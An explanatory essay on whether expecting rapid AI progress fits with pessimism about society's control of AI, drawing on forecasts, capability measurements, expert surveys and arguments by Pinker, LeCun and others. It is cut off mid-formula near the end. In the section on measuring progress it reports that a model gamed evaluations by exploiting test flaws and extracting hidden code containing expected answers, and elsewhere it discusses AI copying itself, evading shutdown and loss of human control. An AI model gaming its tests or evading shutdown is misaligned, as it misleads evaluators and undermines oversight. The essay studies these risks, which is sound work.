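# Can confidence in rapid AI progress be combined with pessimism about society's capacity to control it?

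## What are the two beliefs, and who holds which combination of them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems from leading companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have improved so quickly that some researchers now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human cognitive work, within a year or two. People who debate this prospect disagree about how fast the technology will improve and whether companies, governments and the public will manage it tolerably well. Many observers believe that AI will improve very fast and that society will manage it badly. Some critics find these two beliefs incoherent together, while others think the pessimism about society simply follows from the expectation of fast progress.

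### The speed claim and the control claim

The speed claim is the belief that AI capabilities will advance fast enough to reach or pass human level at most cognitive work within years rather than many decades. It concerns what the systems can do, so a person may accept it and still expect hospitals and law firms to take a generation to adopt them. "Within years" has no exact cutoff, and some forecasts only partly fit. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen offers a weakly held guess that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is most likely one to three decades away, a range that satisfies the speed claim at ten years but hardly at thirty.

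The control claim is the belief that society will fail to slow, steer or cope with AI well enough to avoid serious harm. AI researchers often use "control" in a narrower, technical sense, to mean that a system does what its makers want. But as Nielsen points out, a powerful and entirely obedient system could still do enormous damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that an AGI that obeyed one state would threaten every rival of that state, and the rivals would have reason to seize or destroy it. Solving the technical problem would therefore not disprove the control claim, though failing to solve it would make the claim much more likely to be true.

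Serious harm includes mass unemployment and the decay of elections as well as existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse or loss of human control. Someone can be pessimistic about jobs while still being quite optimistic about human survival.

Control itself comes in several forms, and pessimism about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

*Slowing* means delaying or stopping development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Slowing is difficult because it requires cooperation. Aguirre argues that once a race has begun, no racer can stop alone,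 since each expects the others to rush ahead.

*Steering* means choosing what developers build, and for whom. A commercial chatbot that refuses to help with a bomb is a small example, because its maker has decided which abilities to sell. Aguirre accepts that such safeguards may hinder malicious users, but denies that they address the larger harms, because permitted and profitable uses of AI would be what replaces workers on a large scale and concentrates wealth in a few firms. He also doubts that regulation would prevent these harms, since a safety standard for AI systems does not stop a company from dismissing its staff or a government from watching its citizens.

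*Coping* means limiting the damage once AI is in use. For example, firms that make DNA to order can check each order against the sequences of known pathogens, which protects the public no matter which AI system helped an attacker with the design. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, listed a national policy on this kind of screening among the news of late November 2026. Coping suffers most from rapid progress. Aguirre thinks people could perhaps adapt to many of the disruptions he describes, but only with much more time than they are likely to get.

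He makes the control claim easier to assess by taking one harm at a time. For each, he asks whether very capable AI would allow the harm on a scale not otherwise possible, whether anybody would benefit from bringing it about, and whether institutions exist that would effectively prevent it. If the answers are yes, yes and no, he sees a big problem. The control claim depends on the third answer, and a person can answer that question differently for surveillance than for engineered viruses.

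### Consistency, implication and evidence

Critics who call the two beliefs incoherent are questioning whether both can be true together. The beliefs are consistent if at least one possible future, however improbable, combines fast progress with a failure of control. Implication is a much stronger relation, since fast progress implies a failure of control only if no possible future combines fast progress with good control. Evidence is weaker than implication but stronger than consistency. Fast progress is evidence that control will fail if failure is more probable given fast progress than given slow progress.

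With S for the speed claim and C for the control claim, and setting aside niceties about events of probability zero, the conditions are:

- consistency: P(S and C) > 0
- implication: P(C | S) = 1
- evidence: P(C | S) > P(C | not S)

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions differ. Suppose a woman gives fast progress a probability of 60%. She puts the chance that control fails at 70% if progress is fast and at 30% if it is slow. Fast progress with failed control then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so she thinks the claims are consistent. Fast progress with good control has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, so she doesn't think fast progress implies failed control. She does treat it as evidence of failure, because her overall probability of failed control is 54% and would rise to 70% if she learned for certain that progress would be fast. Her neighbour, who puts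 the chance of failure at 50% in either case, also thinks the claims are consistent but considers them unrelated.

Evidence of this kind works in both directions. On the woman's numbers, learning that control will fail should raise her probability of fast progress from 60% to about 78%. This is partly because slowing AI is one form of control. If society slows AI enough, AGI arrives late, so fast progress implies, almost by definition, that nobody slowed AI very much. But society might still steer the technology well and cope with the shocks, in which case the speed claim would be true and the control claim false.

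Distinguishing these conditions avoids a lot of needless argument. Showing that fast AI progress could go well refutes the claim that fast progress implies society will be unable to control it, but both beliefs could still be true. A survey in which the same people hold both beliefs shows that people combine them, but it doesn't show whether fast progress and weak control tend to occur together.

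### Four positions and their holders

Accepting or rejecting each of the two claims gives four positions. Each has well-known defenders, though some of their statements are much older than others. The newest is from Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is one of the six forecasters behind *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave his odds in a BBC interview in December 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

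Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes the hopeful view in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), as does the investor Marc Andreessen in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change, as do the psychologist Steven Pinker in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). The older works predate the systems of 2026 by years, and their writers may have changed their views since.

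| Position | Holder | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, pessimistic | Kokotajlo | Lifland and colleagues, of whom he is one, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and judge that companies are not on track to align it, that is, to make it pursue the goals they intend. |
| Fast, pessimistic | Hinton | In 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, and doubted that the profit motive would keep people safe. |
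| Fast, pessimistic | Yudkowsky and Soares | In 2025 they argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. |
| Fast, hopeful | Altman | In 2025 he wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had begun, and that society adapts quickly. |
| Fast, hopeful | Andreessen | In 2023 he urged the acceleration of AI and held that any slowing would cost lives. |
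| Slow, hopeful | Narayanan and Kapoor | In 2025 they expected AI to transform the economy over decades, and preferred resilience to restrictions on development. |
| Slow, hopeful | Pinker | In 2018 he denied that intelligence is a boundless power, and trusted engineers to test what they build. |
| Slow, pessimistic | Marcus | In 2024 he called current AI unreliable and accused its makers of bending public policy to their own interests. |

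Several of these people don't fit neatly in their rows. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% means he thinks survival is much more likely than not, so he is a pessimist only in the sense that most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with those odds. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure about the outcome but decline to name a year. Andreessen is clearer about wanting fast progress than about predicting it. Altman's company was among those that backed Amodei's call to slow down, which is odd if he is an untroubled optimist.

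Marcus is pessimistic about control even though he expects slow progress, which should give everyone time to prepare. An unreliable system can still do plenty of harm if companies sell it widely and nobody holds them accountable for its errors. His complaint is about products already on the market, so it would stand even if AGI never came.

The fast pessimists are also less fatalistic than the label suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry" about the prospect of an intelligence explosion in 2027, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. He and his colleagues are pessimistic about the course that companies and governments are now on, but they urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would be pointless if they thought slowing down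 was impossible.

Amodei fits no single row, because his view on control is conditional. There is little doubt that he expects rapid progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that his own company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier while he was asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He is hopeful about control if the laboratories pace themselves, as he is urging them to do, and worried if they do not. Anthropic has also promised to admit outside evaluators to its premises. Its critics are unmoved and accuse the company of planning to hand power to its machines. Zvi records that Amodei answered them at length in November.

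### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Globaia, which charts public data on AI, shows the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, with a doubling every 129 days. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests so often that its score depended heavily on how the testers counted such attempts. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

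Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Faisal's secondhand account in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), AI could complete tasks of about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months, but its results fell below the human standard wherever the work called for judgement.

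The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia's chart shows a record of 174 in November 2026, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in fifteen months, compared with the 17 or 18 expected from the trend, though a single jump may not last.

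AI models with high benchmark scores are not yet good employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The technology writer Ramez Naam raises the same objection to the forecasters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI manages much shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks imply, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

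The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks inside the company, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Globaia notes that the measured speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the trend includes other laboratories' models. The speed-up was also measured on well-specified tasks, so Naam could be right about messy work even if METR is right.

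Forecasts vary widely. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These estimates can change quickly. Only three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

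Nielsen guessed that superintelligence would take much longer, arriving one to three decades after December 2024, between the mid-2030s and the mid-2050s, "absent strong action or disaster". He allowed a considerable chance that it would come sooner or later than that, and he was writing almost two years before METR's report on Anthropic. Most of the disagreement is about speed, since the two definitions are similarly demanding. Nielsen's superintelligence would far outdo an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the AI that Lifland and colleagues think may arrive before 2028 would have to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks.

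## Do people who expect fast progress also expect poor control?

Researchers have often asked people when AGI will arrive and how likely AI is to end in disaster. Finding out whether people who expect fast progress also expect poor control requires asking the same people both questions and comparing the answers person by person. Published comparisons of that kind are scarce, and most of them use existential catastrophe as the measure of failed control. Under such a severe measure, a respondent who expects mass unemployment and rigged elections, but not extinction, counts as an optimist.

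### Specialists in existential risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers took it up. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%.

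So the group as a whole expected fast progress and was pessimistic. Within the group, those who expected AGI earlier tended to give slightly higher risks. The correlation between AGI year and risk was −0.25, on a scale where −1 would mean that an earlier date always went with a proportionally higher risk and 0 would mean no linear relation. Differences in AGI dates therefore account for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates (0.25² = 0.0625). The standard deviation of those estimates was 24 percentage points, so a respondent whose AGI date was one standard deviation earlier than average would tend to give a risk about 6 points higher than average (0.25 × 24), or 40% instead of 34%. That difference is small compared with the range of individual answers, which ran from 5% to 95%.

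Even this small link could be an accident of who filled in the form. A rough 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity z whose sampling error is close to normal:

- z = artanh(−0.25) ≈ −0.255
- standard error of z = 1/√(59 − 3) ≈ 0.134
- interval for z: −0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.134, or about −0.52 to 0.01
- interval for r, after converting back: about −0.48 to 0.01

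The answers are compatible with a fairly strong link and, just barely, with no link. The calculation also treats the 59 respondents as a random sample, which they were not. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. He guessed that those ideas represent perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers conceded that their guests leaned that way, but doubted that the memos had changed many answers. Another critic pointed out that people who think AGI is far off seldom make a career of AI safety, so the guest list favoured people who expect AGI soon as well as people who think the risks are high.

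Selection of this kind distorts correlations as well as averages. Every respondent's even-odds date fell between 2027 and 2045. A correlation measured over such a narrow range usually understates the link in a wider population, just as height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players. Selection can also hide a link altogether if people enter the field either because they expect AGI soon or because they think it is very dangerous. Those who enter while expecting AGI late would then be unusually worried, which would pull the correlation towards zero or even reverse it.

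Self-selection can greatly shift the estimates themselves. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a public discussion of AI existential risk at Harvard gave a median risk of about 50% before it started, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced in between, but a good deal of the tenfold gap comes from who chose to attend.

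### Forecasters who agree that powerful AI is coming

We can learn more about what connects the beliefs by asking people who disagree to work out why. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, brought together 22 people for eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Eleven participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two subject experts. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

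Both groups expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, to arrive by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But the sceptics ended at a 0.12% probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group at 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that for a million years the population stayed below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. A future in which people lived comfortably under the rule of machines would not count, although many would call it a failure of control.

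The question about 2100 can't rule out a disagreement about speed, because a person who expects powerful AI in 2035 and a person who expects it in 2095 would both answer yes. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expect powerful AI within the century, followed by several hundred years in which people remain in charge. This question is also an imperfect measure of speed, since anyone confident that humans will keep control will give a late date for losing it, even if they expect fast progress.

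Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues trace the disagreement to four expectations: how long AI would take to far exceed humans in all relevant domains, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how adequately society would respond to the danger. The list doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from expectations about speed and how much from expectations about society's response. The clearest sign that expectations about society affect estimates of catastrophe comes from only three people. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

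The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their views the most. Most questions about progress were weak cruxes, including those about advances in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy. This suggests that the participants did not regard fast progress as strong evidence of catastrophe. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and evading shutdown. Even learning the answer to that would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

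The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would lead to very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned group gave a similar figure, 40%. The two groups differ mostly in when they expect these outcomes, and the sceptics start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

### AI researchers

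People who publish AI research are a much larger sample and have less of a stake in either view. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023 they collected 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those they contacted. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

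The researchers also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% gave it a probability of at least 10%. The share was highest for the question that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, even though loss of control is only one way AI could lead to extinction and so cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Some of the difference may be due to chance, but either way, small gaps between surveys deserve little weight.

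Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of the respondents, 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. If researchers generally believed that speed ruins control, and cared about control above all, a clear majority should have chosen slower progress. Instead, slightly more chose faster progress (39%) than slower (35%).

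Yet optimism about humanity's future includes hopes for curing diseases as well as avoiding disasters. A researcher might think that fast progress makes AI harder to control and still prefer it because the benefits come sooner. Although the answers show that researchers do not agree that faster progress is worse overall, researchers may still see a connection between speed and control.

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents this time preferred faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current speed. Support for much slower progress had grown from 5% to 9%. About 10% of those invited responded, and probably few of them worked at the leading companies, because these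 companies now publish less at the venues the organisers used to compile their list.

The successive surveys show no steady relation between how soon researchers expect advanced AI and how pessimistic they are about its outcome. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved by only a year, while the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved. From 2022 to 2023, the date came forward by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. From 2023 to 2024, the date came forward by another five years, and the median probability of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%. Different people answered each survey, and the questions about outcomes compared here are not all the same.

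Most researchers are also hard to sort into camps. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. AI Impacts notes that the same people usually have both high hopes and dire concerns. Grace and colleagues have posted their anonymised data, so anyone could calculate the correlation between respondents' timelines and the outcomes they expect. About 1,700 respondents estimated when human-level AI would arrive, and nearly everyone answered the question about long-run outcomes. A sample of that size would estimate the correlation to within about 0.05 either way, five times as precisely as the Summit's sample of 59.

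In a newer and much smaller poll, more than half of the researchers who expected fast progress did not expect a bad outcome. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 66% thought that AGI, which Cybernews defined as at least matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed or would arrive within five years. Only 29% expected AI to have a bad long-term effect on humanity. Even if all of these pessimists were also in the first group, at least 37% of the sample thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years but did not expect a bad effect. Still, nearly two thirds of the sample found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

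The best evidence for two opposed camps comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would come to seek power and its own survival. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows average agreement with four of his statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

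| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers differ from the other groups on every statement. They are more likely to think that existing methods will suffice for AGI, and much less likely to think that anyone can control it. But they made up only about a tenth of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most had come through the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Academics and industry engineers hardly differ on how near AGI is, and the small differences between them show no consistent direction. The first statement also combines when AGI will arrive with whether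 it is worth worrying about, and a person may think it is distant but still worth worrying about.

Field also found that people who wanted AGI soon were more inclined to believe that they could turn it off. This finding concerns when people want AGI, which may differ from when they expect it.

Researchers can share a fear about AI and still disagree about how fast it will progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about how soon it might happen and what governments should do about it, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

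### Trust in institutions

People's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe are a poor measure of their trust in governments and companies. A person may think regulators are hopeless but AI is fairly harmless, or admire regulators but think the problem is too hard for anyone to solve.

American national security experts come closest to expecting both fast AI progress and poor control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of these experts published in September 2026. The median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, and 33% expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Respondents had little confidence that current or proposed measures would match the danger. Several blamed senior officials' lack of technical knowledge, which leaves government dependent on the industry for information. For 61%, the probability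 of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the most they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

The respondents know from the inside how governments behave, so their doubts deserve more weight than most people's. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, supported the work, but its interest does not account for the answers. The overlap between expecting early AGI and expecting a loss of control is far from complete. At least half the respondents put AGI at 2032 or earlier, and only a third expected an irreversible loss of control within the decade, so at least a sixth of the whole sample expected early AGI without expecting that loss.

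People can doubt that society will control AI well and still believe that it could. In the study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if society carried on as usual. A loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Only five risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Much of their pessimism therefore depended on the assumption that society would carry on as usual.

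Members of the public are also pessimistic, but they do not share the experts' expectation of rapid progress. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 63% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In an AI Policy Institute poll cited in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, 83% of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI. Many of that 83% may want regulation without trusting the people who would write it.

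As groups, experts expected more progress in AI than the public did and were also more hopeful about AI's consequences, the reverse of the expected pattern. Portfolio reports that in a long-running panel study, the public expected less AI progress than experts did on 71% of the questions. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults.

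Superforecasters complicate the picture further, because they have evidently expected fast progress in capabilities while considering extinction unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In an earlier tournament, which Grace and colleagues discuss, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The two sets of forecasts come from different panels and dates.

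Among both experts and the public, the people who expect the fastest progress could still be the most pessimistic. Experts differ from the public in income, job security and familiarity with AI, and any of these could make them more hopeful, however fast they expect progress to be.

### What a correlation leaves open

Expecting fast progress and expecting poor control are at most weakly correlated. Specialists in AI risk who expect earlier dates tend slightly to expect higher risks, but researchers in general show no clear tendency. Between experts and the public, the group that expects faster progress expects lower risks. The true link may be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because careless or unstable answers weaken correlations, and respondents' dates can shift by decades when the question is reworded.

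Even if the two beliefs were strongly correlated, we still couldn't tell whether one produced the other. Someone might first conclude that no government will restrain AI companies, and therefore expect AGI sooner. Or both beliefs could come from a general habit of thought. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments as a guide to the future. Someone who trusts long arguments could come to expect both rapid progress and disaster, without either expectation supporting the other. Members of both groups also thought that a change of mind among their own peers would be highly informative, so people may pick up both beliefs from their peers.

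It is more informative than any correlation to ask each person how the risk would change if AGI came sooner or later. The forecaster Eli Lifland, now one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, put that question to readers in 2022 and answered it himself. His overall probability of existential catastrophe from AI was about 50%, made up as follows:

| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival then | Risk of catastrophe if so |
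|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

His estimate of the risk was about 56% if AGI came before 2040 and 47% if it came later. Fast progress was therefore modest evidence of catastrophe for him. If he had become certain in 2022 that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, his estimate would have risen by only about ten percentage points.

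Lifland thought that AGI arriving later would probably help by giving researchers more time for technical safety work, but he was much less sure that it would help governments and companies cooperate. Extra years might bring warning shots, small disasters that frighten people into acting, but they might also let developers who didn't care about safety take the lead.

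## Is it contradictory to think people clever enough to build powerful AI but not to control it?

People who expect both rapid AI progress and poor control seem to hold two opinions of humanity at once. They think it brilliant at building AI and hopeless at managing it. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), finds this combination absurd. His target is the fear that people will give a machine a goal, such as holding the water behind a dam at a set level, and then watch helplessly as it floods a town. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting". Spelled out, his argument about human competence runs as follows:

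1. The disaster can happen only if people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI.
2. It also requires them to put that AI in charge of the world without testing how it works.
3. People gifted enough to do the designing would not be so foolish. (Pinker leaves this step unstated.)
4. So the disaster will not happen.

Pinker makes a similar point about the machine, which would have to be brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet too dim to understand what its makers meant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered an earlier version of this argument in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. Pinker also insists that intelligence and goals are separate, and if he is right, Aaronson sees no reason why a vast intelligence could not serve goals that look insane to people. Such a machine might fully understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else.

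Pinker cites the culture of safety in advanced societies as evidence that gifted people are also careful. Early in the twentieth century, Western countries tolerated shocking numbers of deaths at work, at home and in transport. Governments and engineers then learned from the accident statistics, and death rates fell by more than 95% from their peaks. Pinker complains that people who predict AI disasters write as if none of this had happened. He similarly argues that rich democracies have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but haven't done so because they lack the will and their citizens would not stand for it. He responds "Don't build one" to the idea of a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off.

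Pinker also rejected the claim of rapid progress. In 2019 he considered AI nowhere near general intelligence and doubted that the concept was coherent. Progress since then has made his description of AI systems as idiot savants outdated, but his argument from competence would apply equally to AGI that arrived next year.

### LeCun's version

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the same argument while expecting much more of the technology. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation about a proposed pause in the largest AI projects, he had no doubt machines would match or surpass human intelligence within the next few decades. But he thought it very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent machines and "not smart enough to design good objectives" for them.

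At Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), LeCun argued that AI research and development does not pose an existential threat. According to Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, he told the audience, "If they are not safe, we won't build them in the first place." In an earlier interview with the moderator, Griffiths (2023), he said that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation and improve them gradually. He also said that nobody has an incentive to build a dangerous machine, except people with bad intentions, and that people had abandoned other promising technologies as too dangerous, including nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets.

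In *Munk Debate on AI*, Yoshua Bengio, who argued the other side, replied that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must think there is a problem. In *Munk AI debate*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the disagreement to one about fire. Fires seldom spread through modern cities, so an outside observer can call the danger small, but it is small because fire chiefs think about it constantly. LeCun took the effort to make AI safe for granted, and Byrnes doubts that LeCun's proposed design would work. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake of underestimating how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming, which the researcher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias.

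LeCun's opinion of existing AI is a partial test of his prediction. He told Griffiths that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. More than three years later, language models are still the industry's leading products. He has until mid-2028 to win the bet, and he never thought these models capable enough to threaten humanity. Still, the companies kept building a design that an eminent scientist at one of them considered unsafe.

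### Who are "humans"?

Pinker's argument doesn't show that the two beliefs are inconsistent, because "humans" refers to different people in each half of it. One team is enough to build a powerful AI, but controlling powerful AI requires every team able to release a dangerous system to refrain, or somebody to stop the teams that don't.

Karl von Wendt, who reviewed the Toronto debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, noted that LeCun admitted superintelligence could be dangerous and relied on nobody being stupid enough to build an unsafe one. That is less likely to hold when many developers are able to build one. Suppose N developers could each release the same unsafe system, and each independently refuses with a probability of 95%. They all refuse with a probability of 0.95^N, so the chance that at least one releases the system is 1 − 0.95^N.

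| Developers | Chance of at least one unsafe release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

If each developer has a 95% chance of refusing to release an unsafe system, a release is more likely than not with fourteen developers. To keep the risk from twenty developers down to the 5% that one would pose, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 99.7%. The risk also grows when one developer faces the decision repeatedly. A developer with the same 95% chance of refusing each time has a 40% chance of releasing at least one of ten unsafe systems.

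The idea comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, N people each consider a project that any one of them could carry out alone. Everyone wants only the common good and goes ahead if the project's value appears to be positive. But each sees the true value V plus a random error. If V is negative, a given person wrongly goes ahead with a probability of

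p = 1 − F(−V),

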